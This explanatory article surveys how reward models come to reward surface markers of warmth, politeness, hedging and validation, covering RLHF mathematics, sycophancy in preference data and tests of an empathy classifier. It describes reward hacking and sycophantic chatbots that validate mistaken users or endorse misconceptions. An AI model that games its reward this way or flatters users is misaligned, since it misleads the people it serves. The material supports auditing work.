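# Reward models that reward surface markers of warmth and politeness

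## What reward models score and what counts as a surface marker

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. Human raters cannot grade every response produced in a training run, so chatbot developers use a reward model in their place and train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it did much to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that answer users.

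A reward model's score reflects whatever patterns the model learned from its training data. If the better responses in that data often had kind-sounding wording, an apology or a "how wonderful!" may raise the score regardless of what the user said, and a chatbot trained on that score will produce more of both.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator or another language model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because people and models are far better at telling a good answer from a bad one than at writing a good one.

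A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The loss for each training pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). It is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response scores further above the chosen one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

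*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.6 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt, so anyone auditing a reward model also has to compare responses.

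A reward model is usually an existing language model with a small final layer added to convert its internal state at the last word into a single number. It takes the prompt and response together as input, so it could in principle score how well the response suits the prompt. But the training loss only requires it to score the chosen response above the rejected one, and it can use any feature that achieves this.

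### Training a language model against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. Developers sample N responses to a prompt, score them all with the reward model and show the user the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert reports that successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

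Reinforcement learning goes further. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this can drive the policy into repetitive or nonsensical text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

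KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and large when the policy gives high probability to responses the starting model would hardly ever have written. The coefficient β determines how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty was still the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026.

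It limits the damage from a faulty score but doesn't fix the score. Lambert writes that in over-optimisation, the reward typically keeps climbing through training while the quality people care about rises and then falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In over-optimisation, the policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

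Reward hacking means raising the score through features that do not make the response better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list "politeness inflation" as one form of it, along with wordiness and formatting tricks, in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They hypothesise that combining many human criteria into one number discards the subtle ones and keeps those that are easy to measure, and that a policy then amplifies what was kept because tone is easier to produce than better reasoning. Their hypothesis is a plausible way to organise the known cases.

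Lambert mentions several symptoms familiar from early chatbots: replies that open with "Certainly!", uninformative hedging, self-doubt and too many apologies. He adds that researchers do not yet know which errors in the training process cause which failures. Constant apologies are therefore only weak evidence that a chatbot's reward model is at fault, since the habit could have come from example conversations used earlier in training or from the operator's instructions.

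### Markers and situations

A surface marker is a word, phrase or feature of the text's form that a reader or a simple program can detect without knowing what the response answers. Situational appropriateness is whether the response suits what the user said and needs, which nobody can judge from the response alone. The table lists the markers with invented examples.

| Marker | Example | Where it fits | Where it does not |
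|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm so sorry" | a bereavement | a promotion |
| Affirmation | "You're right to feel that way" | a user ashamed of a normal reaction | a user with a mistaken belief about a drug dose |
| Emotive vocabulary | "heartbreaking", "thrilled" | news that matters to the user | a question about a spreadsheet |
| Thanks and well-wishes | "Thank you for sharing", "take care" | a personal disclosure | a call for first-aid steps |
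| Hedge | "it might perhaps be" | an uncertain prognosis | the boiling point of water |
| Length | five paragraphs | a request for a detailed comparison | a yes-or-no question |

Hedging here means wording that expresses uncertainty or softens a claim. Vagueness is a different fault, a lack of specific content. A reply can hedge and still be precise, as in "probably between 40 and 60", and a reply that sounds certain may give the user no information.

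A response can have surface markers without fitting the question. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses purpose-built rewrites that make a good response longer and move it off the question while keeping it polite and fluent.

Surface markers are still some evidence of politeness. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) reports politeness ratings for more than 10,000 requests that users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made to one another, each rated by five annotators. On a scale where the average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7, Wikipedia requests that expressed gratitude averaged 0.87, those with an apology 0.36 and those with a hedge 0.14. Even without considering who was speaking to whom, the rating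 for "please" depended on its position. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please say more") averaged 0.49, while those with it at the start ("Please do not remove warnings") averaged −0.30.

The same study trained a classifier on words and markers to distinguish the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. It was 83.8% accurate on Wikipedia requests, close to the 86.7% that new human raters achieved. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% on Stack Exchange requests without retraining, compared with 78.2% for a classifier trained on that site. Counting markers therefore works much less well on kinds of text the classifier wasn't trained on.

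### Politeness and empathy as relations

Linguists had reason to expect that wording alone does not determine whether a remark is polite. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, which *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises, each person has a "face", or public self-image, that requests and criticisms threaten. Speakers choose among being direct, affirming the listener (positive politeness), playing down the imposition (negative politeness) and merely hinting. The choice depends on who has power over whom, how well the two know each other and how much the speaker is asking for. Other scholars have disputed the theory's claim to hold in every culture, which if anything strengthens the point about wording. Power also played a role in the data of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, where polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to be elected to higher status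 and became less polite once elected.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three large language models to write feedback on performances such as a piano piece, given the quality of the performance and the speaker's goal. The models relied on negative politeness (hedges and indirectness) even where the human writers built rapport with compliments and interest. Yet when a second group of 156 people chose between human and model replies, they chose the model's in 66% of trials. They may have been responding to something other than the hedges, since the models' replies also reflected the speaker's goal more clearly than the human ones did. But a preference label records only which reply won, so a reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward hedging even if it wasn't why people chose those replies.

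Psychologists also treat empathy as a relation, which requires two parties and a set of circumstances. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard terms. An observer responds to a target, who is in some situation and feels something about it. Emotional empathy is the observer's own felt reaction. Cognitive empathy is the effort of working out what the target thinks and feels, and empathic accuracy is how closely the result matches the target's real state of mind. In one theory, the observer appraises the target's situation on six dimensions, including how pleasant it is, how much control the target expects to have and how certain the outcome seems.

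Their example from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, shows how little the markers may matter. A client who has had a heart attack admits to being scared by pain during exercise. The interviewer answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." This reply is empathic because it is accurate, but a count of markers would score it zero because it contains no apology, affirmation or emotive adjective.

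Language-technology research has often left all this out. Lahnala and colleagues labelled 48 papers on empathy by how they described it. Eight gave no description, ten left readers to infer one from the task, and ten were vague or conflated empathy with related ideas such as sympathy. Some of the papers without a definition associated empathy with politeness and courtesy. Much of the field loosely defined empathy as understanding someone's feelings and responding appropriately, which in practice meant detecting an emotion and matching its tone. Nineteen of the papers evaluated empathy with a single rating that covered only the emotional side, while eight measured emotional and cognitive components with several items. An annotator who has to rate "empathy" without further guidance can easily rate tone instead, and a classifier trained on those ratings may then give little weight to the situation.

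A later experiment by the same group suggests that the vagueness causes practical problems. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one of 18 prediction tasks from nine empathy-related datasets, adapted it to another task, and repeated this across the pairs. How finely a dataset's creators had defined empathy, and how directly their labels measured what they had defined, predicted the benefit from the earlier training better than practical features such as sample size did. Two of the researchers rated the definitions, so those ratings are partly subjective. Still, datasets labelled "empathy" do not all appear to measure the same thing.

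*The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "display" for empathy from conversational agents and reserves "express" for people, who have feelings to express. The paper reports that the agents of the time displayed empathy readily but did poorly at interpreting and exploring a user's experience. An audit of a reward model can leave open whether agents have feelings, but it should check whether a display of empathy scores as high when it responds to the wrong thing.

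### A condolence for a promotion

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user writes "I got promoted!". Suppose that a reward model has come to compute

score = fit + 1.2 × number of markers,

where fit measures how well the reply suits the message. One candidate reply asks "Which role, and when do you start?". It has a fit of 2.0 and no markers, so it scores 2.0. The other runs "I'm so sorry. That sounds heartbreaking. Thank you for sharing this with me." Its fit is −1.0, but it has three markers (an apology, an emotive word and thanks), and it scores −1.0 + 3.6 = 2.6. The gap is 0.6, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the condolence a probability of σ(0.6), about 0.65, of being the preferred reply. On fit alone the probability would have been σ(−3.0), about 0.05.

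How often users see the effect of this error depends on how strongly a policy is optimised for the score. If the starting model writes only these two replies, and writes the condolence once in a hundred tries, best-of-N sampling with 30 candidates will show the user a condolence whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 26% of the time. Under reinforcement learning, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and rescales. With β = 1, the condolence rises only from 1% to 1.8%, while with β = 0.1 it reaches about 80%, even though the reward model's error is the same in both runs.

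The weight of 1.2 could arise from careful, well-meant labeling. Logistic regression would produce it if, among pairs of equal fit that differed by one marker, the reply with the marker had won 77% of the time, since σ(1.2) is about 0.77. That could happen in a dataset where many users bring bad news and the kinder reply usually deserves to win. Language models seldom offer condolences for a promotion, so the training pairs would contain hardly any such replies for annotators to reject, and the reward model would not learn to withdraw the credit when a condolence is out of place.

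In *RRM*, a Google DeepMind paper on more robust reward models, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) separate the contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and responses together, from context-free artifacts, which depend on the responses alone. They note that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. They also prove that ordinary training cannot always establish whether an artifact influenced the judges' choices. The proof uses an extreme case in which signal and artifact are perfectly correlated, so a model can rely on either one and make the same predictions. The correlation in real data is rarely that strong, and when it is weaker, the pairs do carry some information about the artifact's influence. Their observation that both responses in a pair are normally on topic for their prompt matters more in practice, because it means a reward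 model can often rank the pair correctly while ignoring the prompt.

Markers also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them raised the score. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response was the politer one. It was also 29% longer on average and had 37% more hedges, and in 41% of pairs it contained an exclamation mark, which the rejected response never did. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to reward any mixture of politeness, length, hedging and exclamation marks. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets generally, and penalising length may push a policy towards a correlated feature such as flattery or a confident tone.

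An audit can first check whether the preference data favours warm responses too often. It can then test how the reward model scores a marker where it fits and where it doesn't, and search for cues that no one thought to list. The next step is to examine how a policy trained on the score behaves. The last step is the correction, which must remove condolences from replies to a user who has been promoted but keep them in replies to a user who is bereaved.

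## Checking whether human preference data favours warmth

An auditor can start with the labels, before running the reward model. This takes only the preference pairs and a way to tell which of two responses has more of some feature. A count is enough for exclamation marks. For friendliness or agreement, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses.

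### Margins and regressions

The simplest measure is the win–loss margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the feature minus the share in which it has less. If the preferred response is warmer in 300 of 1,000 pairs, cooler in 200 and equally warm in 500, the margin is +10 percentage points. Including ties makes the effect look smaller, because the warmer response wins 60% of the 500 pairs that differ in warmth. A reward model that could use only warmth would learn to score the warmer response about 0.4 higher, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6.

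The margin also picks up whatever tends to accompany the feature. If warm responses are usually longer and annotators like length, warmth will have a positive margin even if no annotator cared about it. A regression tries to separate the two by fitting

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …),

where φ₁ is +1 if response A has more of feature 1, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they are level. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that the score difference comes from a short list of named features. Each weight α estimates the credit a feature earns when the other listed features are equal.

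A regression can adjust only for the features included in it. Its weights are also less reliable when features nearly always occur together, as politeness and exclamation marks can. Politeness and friendliness might each get a small weight even though warmth as a whole mattered a good deal, so it makes sense to compute the margins as well.

### An early regression

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran such a regression on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 24 features, including truthfulness, relevance, politeness, friendliness, optimism and empathy. It saw the whole conversation and was told that an empathetic response shows understanding of the user's emotional state, so the empathy label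 partly captures how well a response fits the situation. The instructions did not define politeness.

The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24, a fifth of the 1.2 in the invented example of the condolence for a promotion. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the model's prior pulls weights towards zero.

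Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred, though authoritativeness ranked above it in some reruns. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Sharma and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effect of agreeing with beliefs the user had stated from that of agreeing with beliefs the user had only implied. The two estimates had a correlation of −0.3, so a fit that gave one a higher weight tended to give the other a lower weight, and the researchers reported their combined effect. When they refitted the model with a sixth of the data left out and with individual features hidden, the weights changed but the broad pattern stayed the same.

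This regression had no term for whether the user was right, so a response that agreed with a mistaken user counted the same as one that agreed with a correct user.

### Validation when the user is right and when the user is wrong

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) takes the situation into account when measuring sycophancy. An LLM judge first labels each claim the user makes as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported, unverifiable or one of a few other categories. It then rates the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

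One of the calibration cases shows why counting kind words would not distinguish a sycophantic reply from a better one. A landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. Both replies say sorry, but the sycophantic one quietly goes along with the plan, while the better one separates a single honest, documented review from a campaign of fake ones.

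The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four responses, and the researchers split each choice into pairs.

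Preferred responses were more validating on average, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties on validation were the most common outcome in all three datasets, ranging from 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, people preferred the more validating response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

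The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for selected kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
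| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for validation occurs where validation is right. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show only cells with more than 100 pairs. The figure for a cell close to that minimum would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one figure.

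The measurement is also noisy. On 299 responses, the judge's verdict on whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time, and in all 24 errors the judge flagged a response that the majority had not. Deciding which of two responses is more validating was harder. Two other LLM judges regraded part of the data, and any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs, counting ties as a verdict. The overall margins were still positive in all three datasets under all three judges, and Community Alignment always had the smallest. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a margin, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger than measured.

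### Do annotators simply like flattery?

If annotators rewarded agreement for its own sake, they would favour it whether or not the user was right. Community Alignment does not fit this prediction, and HH-RLHF fits it poorly, since its margin falls from about 15 points on valid claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones. The same study also measured inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback, which means strongly challenging a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response contained inappropriate agreement more often than the rejected one, by 2.0 points, and inappropriate pushback less often, by 4.1 points. The differences were +2.3 and −2.5 in HH-RLHF, and +0.1 and −0.7 in Community Alignment. Annotators disliked unjustified correction at least as much as they liked unjustified agreement, and a sensible user would dislike it too.

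Other datasets also show small effects. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, the excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. They found more of it in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as small.

Flattery remains a plausible explanation for some of the Chatbot Arena votes. When the user's claim was valid, the margin there was +21.8 points if the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 if the user seemed open to it. When users with an invalid claim invited criticism, the margin was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred the less validating response. The margin also rose with the harm that wrongly agreeing could do, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were apparently warier of agreement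 when the stakes were higher, but Chatbot Arena users, who voted on their own conversations, were not.

Annotators can also choose a sycophantic answer because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception and a reply that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers had not voiced the misconception themselves, so the endorsement was unlikely to flatter them. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Some sycophantic labels in preference data are probably honest mistakes of this kind, and collecting more labels in the same way would repeat them.

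The evidence suggests that annotators prefer validation that is often justified, though people judging replies to their own moral claims sometimes favour validation that is not. The general claim that annotators like flattery is therefore too strong.

### Tone and politeness

Those margins concern agreement with claims. The Meta study's judge counts supportive language as inappropriate agreement only when that language endorses something it shouldn't, so apologies, cheerfulness and thanks need to be measured separately.

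Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model compare responses on 40 traits, including politeness, friendliness, empathy and compliments to the user. For each trait they report a "strength", defined as

strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the trait and the human choice agree beyond chance. The order of the responses is random, so chance agreement is one half, and κ equals the share of relevant pairs in which the trait and the choice agree minus the share in which they disagree. Strength is κ multiplied by relevance, which gives the same difference as a share of all pairs and so equals the win–loss margin.

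In 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena in mid-2024, the traits voters favoured most were structured formatting (a margin of +17 points), wordiness (+16), factual correctness (+11), more examples (+10) and confident statements (+10). None of the warm traits was in the top five, so their margins were at most about 10 points. Responses that acknowledged more limitations or uncertainty had a margin of −5. A reward model trained on these votes alone would be unlikely to learn to favour hedges, although some of those responses may have lost because they also declined to help.

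A later analysis by the website's operators gives tone a larger role. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had already corrected the site's ranking of models for length and formatting, which changed the order. In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji count and a tone label to the regression. A language model, instructed to ignore the user's messages, labelled each response's tone on a scale from very negative to very positive. Positive tone kept a strong positive effect even after the analysts removed the formatting features, while neutral and negative tones counted against a response.

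Arena also reports win rates that don't adjust for which model wrote the response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but they may have won partly because better models wrote them. The analysts acknowledge that positivity may go along with better answers. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and the analysts suggest that users had asked for negativity with prompts such as "Roast me". A tone label can therefore reflect what the user requested even when it is assigned without considering the prompt.

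The two analyses of Chatbot Arena conflict less than they first appear to. The 64% win rate applies only to pairs in which one response is very positive and the other neutral. If such pairs are rare, they add little to a margin calculated over all pairs. The analyses may also cover different models, since Arena began its analysis from the impression that recent models had become more emotionally expressive. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, the public release and the one entered on Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was more enthusiastic in nearly every comparison (strength 0.95), and it dropped in the ranking once Arena controlled for tone and style.

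Politeness is harder to measure than these figures may suggest. When two of the *Feedback Forensics* researchers labelled 101 comparisons by hand, they agreed barely more often than chance on whether politeness was relevant to the pair (κ = 0.09). An LLM judge's politeness labels need checking before anyone draws strong conclusions from a small margin.

A margin near zero can also hide two opposite effects. If an apology helps after a bereavement but hurts in an answer about a spreadsheet, the gains and losses may cancel across a dataset. Oprea and Bâra (2026) reached a similar view in *Preference learning in shades of gray* by training ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. Individual features had weak effects on their own, but combinations of features influenced what the models learned. Splitting the data by situation, as the Meta study did by validity, is therefore more useful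 to an auditor than one figure for the whole dataset.

### Who judges, and in what role

Annotators' instructions and circumstances may explain part of the difference between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite, an HH-RLHF crowdworker plays the user, and a Community Alignment annotator may treat the task as a question about values. These explanations are reasonable, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the kinds of claim people make. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and far more users who seem closed to disagreement. Community Alignment contains more talk about morality and about the users themselves. Language is not the cause, because the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was +0.7 points, as close to zero as in the whole dataset.

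Attitudes to validation also vary within Community Alignment. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims that users made about themselves. Each figure comes from only a few hundred pairs, with three pairs drawn from every four-way choice, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, is the clearest case of annotators favouring politeness. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM participants preferred more polite and less casual language, unlike Chatbot Arena voters, although both groups liked wordy, confident and factually correct responses. In another dataset, MultiPref, several kinds of annotator judged the same 10,000 pairs of responses, so differences in prompts cannot explain their disagreements. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo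 mostly favoured the same traits, but experts had the weakest preferences and GPT-4 Turbo the strongest. For example, the margin for formal language was 10 or 11 points among experts, 12 or 13 among non-experts and 17 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that the AI annotator may follow simpler rules. Developers who replace human annotators with an LLM judge may therefore strengthen stylistic preferences already present in the human labels.

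Asking annotators what they value is not enough to establish what their labels reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 responses. Before rating, participants scored how much seven qualities mattered to them, and they scored helpfulness and factual accuracy highest. When responses to the same prompt were compared, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities, although the survey had asked about none of these three features. Concrete requests were more informative than abstract priorities, since participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. An annotator could therefore sincerely rank accuracy first and still produce labels from which a reward model learns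 to favour style.

### How sound labels can teach a bad rule

Careful labels can mislead a reward model about validation, just as they can about condolences. In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one reply that validates the user's claim and one that challenges it. The user is right in 900 pairs, and annotators choose the validating reply in 80% of those. The user is wrong in the other 100, and annotators choose the challenging reply in 80% of those. Overall, annotators choose the validating reply in 740 of the 1,000 pairs.

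A reward model that ignores whether the user is right will learn to score the validating reply about 1.05 higher, since σ(1.05) is about 0.74, and it will pick the annotators' choice in 74% of pairs. A model that checks each claim can reach 80%. Learning to check claims is much harder than learning to recognise agreement, yet it improves accuracy by only 6 points. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were wrong, the gain would shrink to 1.2 points. When a user is wrong, the simpler model still gives the validating reply a 74% chance of being preferred, although annotators chose it only 20% of the time in those cases.

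Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that reward models could learn this kind of link from real preference data, because so much of the validation in that data is deserved. This remains an inference, since they did not train a reward model on the labels, and their one training experiment used rubrics written for LLM judges. Oprea and Bâra offer some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, as the models they trained on HH-RLHF responded more to supportive framing in context than to isolated keywords.

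Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had used in training Claude 2. The reward model's own training data included part of HH-RLHF. The model scored persuasive sycophantic replies above bare corrections for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored corrections higher when they came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. The large difference between the results for bare and explained corrections suggests that much of the 95% was due to a preference for fuller answers.

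The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful replies higher. When the researchers placed a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, the reward model penalised more of the sycophantic replies without retraining. Its tendency to favour agreement therefore depended partly on the prompt.

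## Testing whether an empathy classifier reads the situation

A scorer can learn to rely on wording even when its training labels are sound, so an auditor has to test the scorer as well as its data. Researchers ran one of the clearest such tests on an empathy classifier, a model trained to label how much empathy a text expresses. Developers use these classifiers to grade chatbots and sometimes to train them.

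### EPITOME's three mechanisms

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced the classifier and a framework called EPITOME. (Ashish Sharma's group is not the one that studied sycophancy.) EPITOME covers written replies to people who post about their troubles on mental-health forums. It separates three ways of communicating empathy, and an annotator rates each as absent, weak or strong. The examples in the table answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

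| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | asks about feelings or experiences the post left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

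Annotators were supposed to rate each reply in light of the post. But most of these examples would suit almost any unhappy post, and "I understand how you feel" gets a weak rating whether or not the writer understood the post.

The researchers trained eight crowdworkers by phone and with practice posts. The crowdworkers then labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, 7,062 from the peer-support network TalkLife and 3,081 from Reddit. They also highlighted the words that justified each label, called rationales. In "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", the first sentence is the rationale for a strong interpretation. Agreement between pairs of crowdworkers averaged κ = 0.69.

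The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that converts text into numerical representations, one for the post and one for the reply. An attention layer identifies which parts of the post are relevant to each word of the reply and adds that information to the reply's representation. The classifier uses this combined representation to predict a level and mark the rationale words. The researchers trained a separate version for each mechanism. On Reddit, the predicted level was right for 79% of replies on emotional reactions, 84% on interpretations and 93% on explorations.

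This design gives the classifier access to the situation, but a result in the same paper suggests that the classifier made little use of it. When the researchers retrained the classifier without the post, its Reddit accuracy on emotional reactions fell only from 79.4% to 79.2%, and neither of the other mechanisms lost a full percentage point. The post helped more with finding rationales and with the rarer levels of exploration, and Sharma and colleagues stress those gains. Nearly everyone who posts on these forums is in distress, so a kind phrase is seldom out of place there, and the post could add little to the classifier's accuracy.

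### From feedback tool to training reward

The classifier was originally meant to give feedback to volunteers on support platforms. In a small trial, three people rewrote replies with its help and raised their average score from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One of them changed "Days end, tomorrow is a fresh start" to "I'm sorry that today sucks, but tomorrow is a fresh start". The new version is kinder, but it also shows that a writer can earn a higher score by adding very little.

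Other researchers soon used models built on EPITOME to evaluate chatbots. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, went further and made such classifiers part of a training reward. They trained new ones on EPITOME's Reddit data and defined

empathy reward = exp(−L),

where L adds up, over the three mechanisms, how far the level of the chatbot's reply departs from that of a human reply to the same message. The reward is highest when the levels match, so a policy gains nothing by piling on more sympathy than the human did. It could still reach the right level with a stock phrase. *REALTALK*, a dataset of long-term conversations, has no such ceiling. *REALTALK* (2025) turns the three mechanisms into instructions for an LLM judge, which gives each one 0 to 2 points and adds them up.

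### A baseline without the post

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, asked how well a classifier could do without access to the post. They gathered the rationale phrases from EPITOME's training data into three sets, one for each mechanism. Their program splits each new reply into sentences and measures how similar each sentence is in meaning to every stored phrase. It keeps only the highest similarity for each mechanism, and a small classifier converts these three numbers into a level. The program marks a whole sentence as a rationale when its similarity to a stored phrase exceeds 0.7.

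The table compares this baseline with EPITOME's model and with always giving the most common answer. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and weights every level equally, however rare. The rationale score measures how well the marked words match the ones annotators highlighted.

| Measure | Mechanism | Most common answer | EPITOME's model | Baseline without the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
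| Accuracy | Emotional reactions | 66.4 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| Accuracy | Interpretations | 54.6 | 84.0 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy | Explorations | 83.9 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| Macro-F1 | Emotional reactions | 26.6 | 74.5 | 59.5 |
| Macro-F1 | Interpretations | 23.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Macro-F1 | Explorations | 30.4 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| Rationale score | Emotional reactions | 67.0 | 53.6 | 70.3 |
| Rationale score | Interpretations | 54.9 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
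| Rationale score | Explorations | 84.5 | 71.6 | 86.9 |

The baseline was more accurate than EPITOME's model for every mechanism but had a much lower macro-F1 for two of them, probably because it did badly on rare levels. Only 148 of the 3,081 Reddit replies contain a strong emotional reaction, so a classifier can miss nearly all of them and still be accurate overall. The comparison is also a little inexact, because the figures for EPITOME's model come from the original paper and, with no official test set, the two models were probably scored on different random samples.

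Lee and colleagues emphasise the rationale scores, where the baseline beat EPITOME's model by up to 16.7 points. That result is weaker than it looks because about two-thirds of Reddit replies contain no emotional reaction, and leaving those replies unmarked counts as correct. Always giving the most common answer, which here apparently means marking nothing, accounts for 13.4 of the 16.7 points.

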